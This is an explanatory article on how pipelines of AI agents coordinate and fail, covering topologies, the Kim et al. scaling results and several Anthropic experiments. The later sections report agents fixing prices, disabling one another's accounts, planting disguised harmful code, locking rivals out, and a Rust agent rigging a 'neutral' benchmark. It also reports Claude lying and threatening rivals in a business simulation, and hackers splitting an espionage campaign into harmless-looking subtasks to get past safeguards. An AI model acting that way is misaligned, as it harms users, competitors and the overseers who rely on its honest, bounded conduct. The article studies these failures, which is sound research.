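# Emergent coordination and fragility in pipelines of interacting AI agents

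## What is a pipeline of AI agents, and when does a behaviour belong to the whole?

In a pipeline of AI agents, the output of some agents becomes the input of others. An agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and memory that let it act over several steps instead of just answering one question. Companies have begun to build such pipelines partly because their own work is already organised this way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of setting up a new employee, where one agent handles the hiring records, another opens the computer accounts, a third sets up the pay, and each needs something from the others.

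A pipeline of AI agents can do things that no test of a single agent revealed, and replacing just one agent can change the pipeline's behaviour. On safety, Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

### From model to pipeline

The language model takes text in and puts text out, and it keeps nothing between calls. The software around the model, called the harness, feeds it input, runs its tool calls and reads its output. A tool is anything the model can use through the harness, such as a web search, a database or a calculator. The model can only write a request in an agreed format, which the harness carries out before adding the result to the text the model reads next. Short-term memory is the text in the context window, which holds what the model can take in at once. Long-term memory is kept in outside storage until the harness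 fetches it into the context window.

Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffolding, which is the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. Many product makers use "harness" for both. Two products with the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and harness together.

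Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the agent's loop as three equations. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*(*t*), which begins with the task. It chooses an action based only on that history, *a*(*t*) = π(*h*(*t*)), where π is the model's way of deciding. The environment returns an observation, *o*(*t*) = *E*(*a*(*t*)). The harness then adds the action and observation to the history, cutting text if the history outgrows the context window, and the loop repeats. A message from another agent enters the history just as a search result does, and can alter every later choice.

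For example, a bank that wants a report on a company before lending to it might run four AI agents in sequence. The researcher collects figures from the company's filings and the news. The analyst uses them to work out how heavy the company's debt is and where its profits are heading. The writer turns the analysis into a five-page report, and the reviewer checks the report and approves or rejects it.

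A handoff occurs when one agent passes work to the next, and the context passed along matters as much as the work. The researcher may have read three hundred pages, but the analyst receives only two. If the company changed its accounting year and the researcher left that out, the analyst will compare twelve months with nine and have no reason to suspect a mistake. A single agent avoids this loss because every step can draw on the whole history, whereas a group of agents has to compress what it knows into messages. Kim and colleagues call this overhead a coordination tax.

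The interface is the agreed form and channel of a handoff. Between the researcher and the analyst, it might be a table with amounts in millions of dollars and a label naming the sender. It also covers what the recipient may do. For example, the reviewer can reject a draft but not rewrite it. Clear interfaces suit current models. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents can work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

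### Five arrangements

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others. Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, any of which could produce the bank's report.

| Arrangement | Who sends to whom | The company report |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one history holds everything | One agent searches, calculates, writes and rereads its own draft |
| Independent | Each agent sends only to an aggregator | Four agents study the company without contact, and the aggregator puts their texts end to end |
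| Centralised | An orchestrator exchanges messages with every other agent; the others have no direct links | An agent in the role of managing editor sets tasks for the researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer and carries results between them |
| Decentralised | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | The four read one another's work and argue over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised form, plus some direct links | The managing editor still sets the tasks, but the analyst can ask the researcher about a doubtful figure |

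A single agent that criticises its own draft is still a single agent, because the criticism happens inside one history. In Kim and colleagues' version of the independent arrangement, the aggregator doesn't compare answers or take a vote, so if one agent puts revenue at 410 million dollars and another at 401 million, both figures reach the bank. They designed it this way so that any gain would have to come from parallel work and not from correcting errors.

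An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among specialist agents and collects their results. Its designer has to decide whether it may overrule a specialist, how it merges conflicting answers, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work is done. Anthropic has built a research system this way, with a lead agent and subagents that each have their own tools and instructions. Specialists generally do not see the full task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so an orchestrator that divides it badly spoils all the work that follows. Letting all the agents communicate directly removes that bottleneck but requires more links. Four agents need six links and ten agents need forty-five, whereas an orchestrator with ten specialists needs only ten.

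The bank's original line is strictly none of the five, because each agent hands work directly to its neighbour and to no other agent. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (deciding who does what). In a strict chain, the designer has done most of the coordination in advance by fixing the order, but the agents still choose their own steps. If a program just runs a fixed series of model calls, Reid and colleagues call it a workflow, not an agent system, though errors can cascade through that too.

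Two systems with the same topology can still differ in how often their agents exchange messages, whether the agents share one goal or have several, and whether they remember earlier jobs. No arrangement is best in every case. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the most reliable predictor of whether extra agents help is how well one agent does alone.

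### Three senses of "emergent"

Writers on such systems often call their behaviour emergent, and the word covers claims of very different strength.

The weakest sense of emergence is that the whole has a property its parts lack. Nearly everything qualifies, including file cabinets and decks of cards, as Chalmers (2002) observes in *Varieties of Emergence*. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this "nominal" emergence. Which property the whole has can still matter a great deal. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts how a hacking group had Anthropic's model Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which the group then gave to other Claude agents. The subtasks amounted to an attack only in combination, but the hackers knew what the combination would do, so a property of the whole need not be surprising.

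A stronger claim is that tests of the parts alone do not predict the whole. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, considers systems in which each part's next state depends on the states of its neighbours. We can know how such a part behaves in isolation, or in a few simple settings, without knowing how it will behave in all settings. Language-model agents fit this description well, since their actions depend on a history that other agents help to write. For safety testing, Anderson concludes that a single-agent test might in theory bring out a worrying behaviour in one agent but cannot show how a larger group would evolve.

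The strongest claim is that the parts cannot explain the whole at all. In the philosopher C. D. Broad's classic 1925 version, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, even someone with complete knowledge of the parts "in isolation or in other wholes" could not deduce some properties of the whole. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds no evidence that this strong kind of emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

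The evidence on AI agents bears on the two more modest claims, about new properties and about prediction. It does not support the idea that a pipeline's behaviour cannot be explained. Engineers can keep a transcript, the complete record of a run, including its outputs, tool calls and intermediate results, and use it to trace a failure from message to message. The transcript does not show why a model responded to a particular message as it did, but this gap concerns the individual agent and would exist even if that agent worked alone.

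*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as system behaviour that "cannot be deduced or explained" from the single components but arises through their interaction. The components and their interaction, taken together, can still explain such behaviour. In the narrower sense useful for engineering, emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction and that nobody finds by examining the members one at a time.

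### Two sensible rules and a standstill

Suppose the bank tells its writer not to close the draft until the reviewer has finished, and tells its reviewer not to start until the writer has finished. Both rules are reasonable, since the first keeps uncorrected drafts from going out and the second saves the reviewer from commenting on an unfinished draft.

A tester now checks each agent separately. The writer closes a draft that has a complete set of comments and waits, as instructed, when there are no comments. The reviewer reviews a finished draft and leaves an unfinished one alone. All four tests pass. Then the bank connects the two agents. At the start neither has finished, so each waits for the other, and nothing happens for as long as the system runs. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. More tests of the same kind would not have caught it, because waiting is the correct response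 for each agent in that situation. The fault lies in the combination of the two agents' states, which neither agent's tests include.

Real agents do this too. *DPBench* (2026) tests agents that need the same resources at the same time, using a puzzle that originated with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and keep it, they deadlock and nobody eats. When five agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest and highest rates among five models. When the agents took turns, four of the benchmark's six models never deadlocked, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 16 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate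 also fell to zero in simultaneous play when its instructions put the forks in a fixed order. Like turn-taking, this changed the rules of interaction but not the model.

Bedau reserves the term "weak emergence" for behaviour that follows from the parts in such a complicated way that one has to simulate the system step by step to find out what it does. The standstill between the writer and the reviewer doesn't qualify, because anyone who reads their two instructions together can predict it. Component tests still miss it because they never examine the two instructions together. With language models, though, reading the instructions is seldom enough. Much of what an agent will do depends on its model's training, which can't be read like an instruction, so running the whole system is often the only way to learn how it behaves.

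Suppose the same line had worked for months because the old reviewer commented on whatever draft it found. The bank then installs a more careful reviewer that refuses to touch unfinished work. The new agent may well score higher than the old one when tested alone, but it brings the whole line to a halt. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can fundamentally change a multi-agent system, and they advise re-testing any agent that has received an update. That advice is sound, but re-testing this reviewer by itself would not reveal the problem.

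Anyone who builds or runs a pipeline faces two questions. The first is what the agents do together that they would not do apart. Riedl (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, formalizes this question as whether a group is a team or just a set of individuals running in parallel. The second is what changes when one agent is replaced and the rest stay the same. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other. For example, four agents may gain nothing from working together and still fail when a new researcher agent reports in thousands of dollars instead of millions.

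## When do several agents do better than one?

The most basic question about a group of agents is whether it completes more tasks than a single agent with the same resources. Earlier comparisons often did not settle this, because the group had different instructions or tools, or more computing time, than the agent it beat. Kim and colleagues kept all three the same while they varied the model and the arrangement of agents. They first published the study in December 2025, and the revised version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one arrangement and one benchmark.

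### The same budget, divided up

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-5 was the strongest. Kim and colleagues ran each model as a single agent and in independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups. A group normally had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement needed one. The researchers tested all nine models on four benchmarks but only eight on two more, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 before those two were run. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt in every arrangement, so three agents had to share what a single agent had to itself.

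The table gives the single agent's success rate and how that rate changes for two kinds of group, one whose members don't communicate with each other and one with an orchestrator.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts scattered over many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
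| Terminal-Bench | System administration from a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | Routine office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The changes are relative. On Finance Agent, the orchestrator and its specialists raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks, and on PlanCraft the independent group lowered it from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average.

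Transcripts from the two extremes show why they differ. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two jobs only produced messages. A question about a merger was easier to divide. One agent read the regulatory news, another read the company's filings and a third worked out the effect on operations, and none had to wait for the others. A single agent given the same question ran its searches one after another and did not look widely enough.

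Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because Kim and colleagues gave Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost equal complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419, on a scale from 0 to 1). The important difference is that each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before.

### The 45 per cent threshold and the cost of tools

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's success from measured properties of the model, the task and the arrangement. Two of its terms describe how the effect of adding agents depends on how well one agent does alone. Their sum is (0.040 − 0.236*P*) × *N*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate and *N* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The expression in brackets is zero when *P* = 0.170, or a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that point, adding agents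 lowers the score predicted by these two terms, because coordination takes as much effort as before and there is less left to gain. A third term slightly raises the predicted score for larger groups when their work overlaps, but Kim and colleagues leave it out when they calculate the threshold.

The threshold is imprecise. The 0.040 estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be much higher or lower. The 0.236 estimate has a p-value of 0.004, but this rises to 0.105 after allowing for the fact that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call diminishing returns their most robust finding, but the effect that holds after this correction is that systems of every kind score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. That is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that extra agents help less on those tasks.

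Direct checks give the 45 per cent rule better support. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it matched the outcome in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, although each pairing had only twenty tasks per arrangement. Results for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus also fit the rule. GPT-5.2 solved 45 per cent of tasks alone and 48 per cent in its best group, whereas Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 34 to 48 per cent. However, a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain. Single agents score well below the threshold on Terminal-Bench, and adding an orchestrator still made results worse. It seems safest to treat a score above the threshold as a warning that a group may not be worth building.

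The second pattern is what Kim and colleagues call the tool-coordination trade-off. Every arrangement with several agents takes more turns to finish a job than a single agent does. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. With the total budget fixed, each agent in a group has less room to read tool descriptions, make calls and process the results. Kim and colleagues argue that this hurts most when there are many tools.

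The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The relevant regression term multiplies efficiency (success divided by the relative number of turns) by the number of tools. Its coefficient of −0.096 also loses significance after the correction for six benchmarks. Taken literally, the negative sign means that efficiency matters less as the number of tools grows, but the explanation requires it to matter more. And on Workbench, which has the most tools (sixteen), decentralised groups did slightly better than one agent, scoring 66.4 per cent against 62.9 per cent.

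Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, gives having too many tools as a reason to split work among several agents. An agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one, particularly when several business systems offer similar operations. Giving each system its own specialist agent avoids this confusion. But the guide says developers should first try letting one agent look up tools as it needs them, which can cut token use by up to 85 per cent.

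### How well the equation predicts

The regression accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of overhead, message traffic and redundancy add very little.

Yet the full equation identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The two results are compatible. If an equation predicts 60 per cent for one arrangement and 50 for another, and the real figures are 40 and 30, both predictions are 20 points too high, but the equation still ranks the arrangements correctly.

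The held-out configurations behind the 87 per cent figure used the same benchmarks and the same nine models as the rest, so the figure does not measure how well the equation works for new ones. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best for all three, with 56 per cent success. Hybrid groups scored between 39 and 44 per cent, and for each model a centralised or decentralised group did better. Anyone choosing an arrangement for a new model should therefore test the alternatives rather than rely on the equation.

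### What the figure 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups, which have no orchestrator, amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that independent groups get seventeen times as many answers wrong as single agents. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, and seventeen times that would be more than nine failures for every task attempted.

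The study defines error amplification in two ways. One is the task-level factor, the ratio of final error rates, *E*(group) / *E*(single), where *E* is the share of tasks not solved. Independent groups solved 37.0 per cent of tasks and single agents 46.6 per cent, so the ratio is 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.18. Kim and colleagues report a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are scores on the trace-level factor, which measures how much extra computational work arises from coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues estimate it by analysing the tokens in execution traces, or transcripts. Decentralised groups score 7.8 and hybrid groups 5.1. Independent agents have the highest score, even though they have no coordination that could fail and the study's own error count records no coordination failures for them. The trace-level factor also doesn't predict success once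 the regression takes other factors into account (p = 0.658).

Counts of factual errors also suggest that checking helps. Groups in which an orchestrator or a peer examined the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4 per cent fewer on Finance Agent, where figures are easy to verify. Groups of independent agents made 4.6 per cent more errors than single agents. These figures do not measure the chance that one agent's mistake will pass to the next.

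### Finding software flaws and building a game

A budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny for commercial agents. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on a much larger scale. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they could divide the work and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that couldn't communicate with one another, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

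With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The raw totals aren't a fair comparison because the coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens. They found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories that Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to. With the same number of tokens and in the same directories, the coordinating agents would therefore have found roughly 32 flaws, compared with the independent agents' 21. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in cost per flaw found in those directories.

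So most of the advantage came from the freedom to search elsewhere. The agents moved to wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. We can't tell from this experiment how much of that required a forum, because the independent agents had neither the forum nor the freedom. Only twelve flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, while the independent agents found only nine that the group missed.

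When agents work on separate projects, a flaw missed in one does no harm to agents working on another. To test agents that do depend on one another, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents could form their own teams, take roles such as core programming and play testing, or obey one agent designated as chief executive. How they were organized made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

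The models did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that were merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and it takes effect only when someone merges it. Anthropic also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to the files where the agent itself had written most.

| Models | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
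|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and fewer as the group grew | Agents changed the same files and got in one another's way |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Low, since agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both abandoned many of them after conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts because they worked on separate files, so judging them by merge rate alone would have made them look like good collaborators. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes merged, and even they did not produce a game worth playing.

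### A dispute between builders

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice one day apart. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Its example is a request to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. An orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and draws something like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves incorrectly, and a final agent has to combine the two. Showing both subagents the original request would help, but they would still choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work.

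Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share their full history, not just individual messages, and every action involves unstated decisions, so agents acting separately will make conflicting ones. The simplest design that follows both principles is a single agent that does all the work in sequence. For jobs too long for its context window, he suggested a second model that compresses the history into its main events and decisions.

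Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), published the next day, reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. When asked to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched them one by one and failed.

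Groups can use more tokens than one context window can hold, and Anthropic wrote that they work mainly because they use enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. The 90.2 per cent gain therefore came from extra agents and extra tokens together. Kim and colleagues found almost no gain from an orchestrator on the related BrowseComp-Plus when token use was held equal. The models and tests differ, but the contrast fits Anthropic's explanation.

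Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic said most coding, which is Cognition's business, is a poor fit for groups of agents because fewer parts of it can be done at the same time. Whether a task suits several agents depends mainly on whether one agent's choices constrain another's. Two agents writing parts of one program will almost inevitably make conflicting choices, a problem that doesn't arise when they look up the boards of two different companies.

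Both have since revised their advice and now agree more closely. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic told developers to start with one agent. It had seen teams spend months building elaborate groups of agents, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. It considered several agents worth the extra tokens, typically three to ten times as many, in three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when the work can run in parallel, and when specialists need different tools or instructions. Anthropic also warned against dividing work by role, the most obvious method. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the job. Anthropic recommended that the agent that builds a feature also write its tests, because it already knows what the feature is for.

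Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that some groups of agents now work at Cognition, provided that only one agent writes and the others contribute information or criticism. One of these arrangements contradicts part of his earlier advice. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58 per cent of them severe, and it does best when it shares no context with Devin beforehand. Yan's explanation is that a model's judgement gets worse as its context fills up, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work backwards from the code, so it may question a mistake that came from the user. Devin then needs its fuller context to decide which comments to act on.

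Cognition also uses some copies of Devin as managers that split large tasks among other copies, but Yan still considers free-form networks of agents that negotiate with one another "mostly a distraction".

Some very large groups have still succeeded. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had sixteen agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux kernel, at a cost of $20,000. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of agents had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof took just under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. Two months later Anthropic described how 1,000 agents had reproduced it.

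Yan had already pointed out that the compiler and similar demonstrations share a simple test of success. In Lean, every intermediate theorem also has an exact statement, and once one agent has proved it, the others can use it without knowing how the proof goes. This makes the interfaces about as clean as they can be. Even so, according to Columbia DAPLab (2026), early attempts failed because agents lost their place and repeated one another's work. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which statements depend on which and lets agents search for existing results. The later team of 1,000 used general tools and a shared database.

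These successes haven't made large groups the default. In October 2026, between the two Fermat announcements, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay, if the main agent receives context and tools as it needs them.

### How designed teams go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, is the best-known classification of these failures and lists fourteen types. The people who labelled the cases agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kim and colleagues, who built on this classification, group the failures under specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. The builders' own accounts include examples of each.

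Specification failures come from the instructions agents are given. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Other early versions started fifty subagents for a simple question. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and limits on its task. It also wrote rules for how much effort to spend on a question.

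The Flappy Bird example is a case of misalignment between agents, where each agent does a defensible job but the results don't fit together. Yan describes another case at Cognition, where manager agents assume their subordinates have the same information they do, and subordinates don't share useful discoveries with the other agents unless someone has built that in. He attributes this to training, since models have rarely been trained in settings that required such messages.

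Verification fails when the check is missing or superficial. Anthropic found that a checking agent often runs one or two tests, sees them pass and approves the work. Its remedy is to require the checker to run the full test suite and try inputs that should fail.

For newer counts, Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their own runs into four types, which cut across the three headings.

| Type of error | Single agent | Centralised group | Another arrangement |
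|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% | Independent: 16.8% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% | Hybrid: 26.4% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% | Independent: 24.1% |
| Coordination failure | None possible | 1.8% | Hybrid: 12.4% |

An orchestrator helped most with omitted information, even though handoffs lose a lot of context. It receives every agent's results and can notice what is missing from one of them. The hybrid groups also had an orchestrator, but their extra direct links between agents led to misread messages, conflicting assignments and disagreement about how much of the work was done. Their rounding errors also grew as figures passed from agent to agent.

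All these are failures at a task a designer set. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents also fixed prices and sabotaged one another's work, though nobody had asked them to.

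## What do groups of agents do that nobody told them to do?

Price-fixing or sabotage by a group of agents is best called emergent when the interaction itself produced the behaviour. Two more ordinary explanations have to be ruled out first. Every copy of the model may already have had the tendency, and the group only gave it more chances to show. Alternatively, one agent may have started the behaviour and the others picked it up.

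### Thirty agents, one branch name

In some of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, agents made similar choices with almost no influence from one another. In an early version of the game-building test, thirty agents running the same model started at the same moment, and eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject matter, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was free to build anything impressive, more than half its members chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

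Agents differ only in their model, scaffolding and context. When all three are alike, agents tend to make the same choice, even from an enormous number of options. Thirty copies working separately would presumably have chosen the same branch name about as often as thirty working together. A duplicate name does harm only when two agents need to use it, which is why the problem appears in a group. This is a correlated failure, and calling it "emergent" does not help explain it. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and not all of them are Claude, but still much less than among people.

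The group mattered more in an experiment where agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place thirty times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Requesting more often is a sensible response to a full queue, but it also fills the queue. Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent behaved with the queue to itself, so we can't tell how much of this behavior was habit and how much was a reaction to congestion. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

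In another game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all of them do better if nobody does. Agents played it repeatedly and could talk between rounds, but they still settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores.

### Sellers who match prices

A cartel looks more like group behaviour, since a lone seller has nobody to fix prices with. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers of the same product compete only on price. In the simplest version of the theory, sellers with equal costs undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent had already written in round 1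 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, since fierce competition between sellers with equal costs also leads to equal prices. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

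Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When the company left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This suggests that training had already given the model much of the tendency to collude, and that it needed only other agents to collude with.

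### Whom to believe

Groups also go wrong when their members believe too much or too little of what the others tell them. To measure gullibility, Anthropic had one agent make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts sent it partly overlapping reports. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that a source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

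The scouts were scripts, so this tested a single agent. It measures how easily that agent accepts a false message, which affects what can spread through a group, but it involved no spread between agents.

Another Anthropic experiment does compare a group with a single agent. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong candidate, but each agent also had private facts, and all the facts together pointed to the right one. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

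A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the facts were sufficient and the model could use them. When Anthropic divided the facts among four copies of a model, a majority chose the right option in only 17 to 36 per cent of episodes for every model but one. Guessing would have done about as well, since four agents voting by coin toss would reach a correct majority 31 per cent of the time, if ties count as failures. The exception was Mythos 5, whose groups reached about 85 per cent.

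Of the study's experiments, this one best fits the word "emergent", because the model, the problem and the evidence stayed the same and only the way the evidence was divided among agents changed. The agents' discussion drifted towards what they all already knew. An agent either never mentioned its private fact or dropped it once the others seemed to agree, as people in such experiments also do. A tester might still detect this weakness in a single agent by giving it a private fact and three scripted colleagues who disagree. An ordinary single-agent test misses it because nobody disagrees with the agent.

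Making agents more sceptical to protect them from the lying scout also makes them less likely to listen to the one colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on the source and the situation. Agents so far have no equivalent of the reputations, courts and peer review that help people decide whom to trust.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's conflict experiment gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions, a mistake that could happen in any company. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the same Python program, on a machine they shared, in a different programming language, and didn't mention the other two copies. It ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

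All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Some episodes ended by force when one agent locked the others out, some ended when all but one gave up, and some ended in a truce. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours.

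The experimenters gave the agents contradictory orders, so the disagreement isn't emergent, but the escalation may be. When one agent restores its own version of the program, it wipes out another's, and the other agent sees the repair as an attack that calls for a stronger defence. An agent doing the same job alone would have nobody to sabotage. The model still matters a lot, since the same situation escalated with Opus 4.6 but ended peacefully with Mythos 5.

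These truces need to be interpreted with some care, because Anthropic counts any settlement that all three agents accept. In some episodes, Mythos agents locked out their rivals, then reversed this and negotiated. In several others, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losers conceded gracefully, abandoning what their users had asked for. In many of the episodes that ended well, agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which is presumably what a user would want.

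### How a population settles on a name

When agents have tools and hours to use them, it is hard to separate a tendency of the model from an effect of the group. In a much simpler experiment, a group habit can be traced from the first move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five encounters but didn't know it belonged to a population, and agents were rewarded only for matching their current partner.

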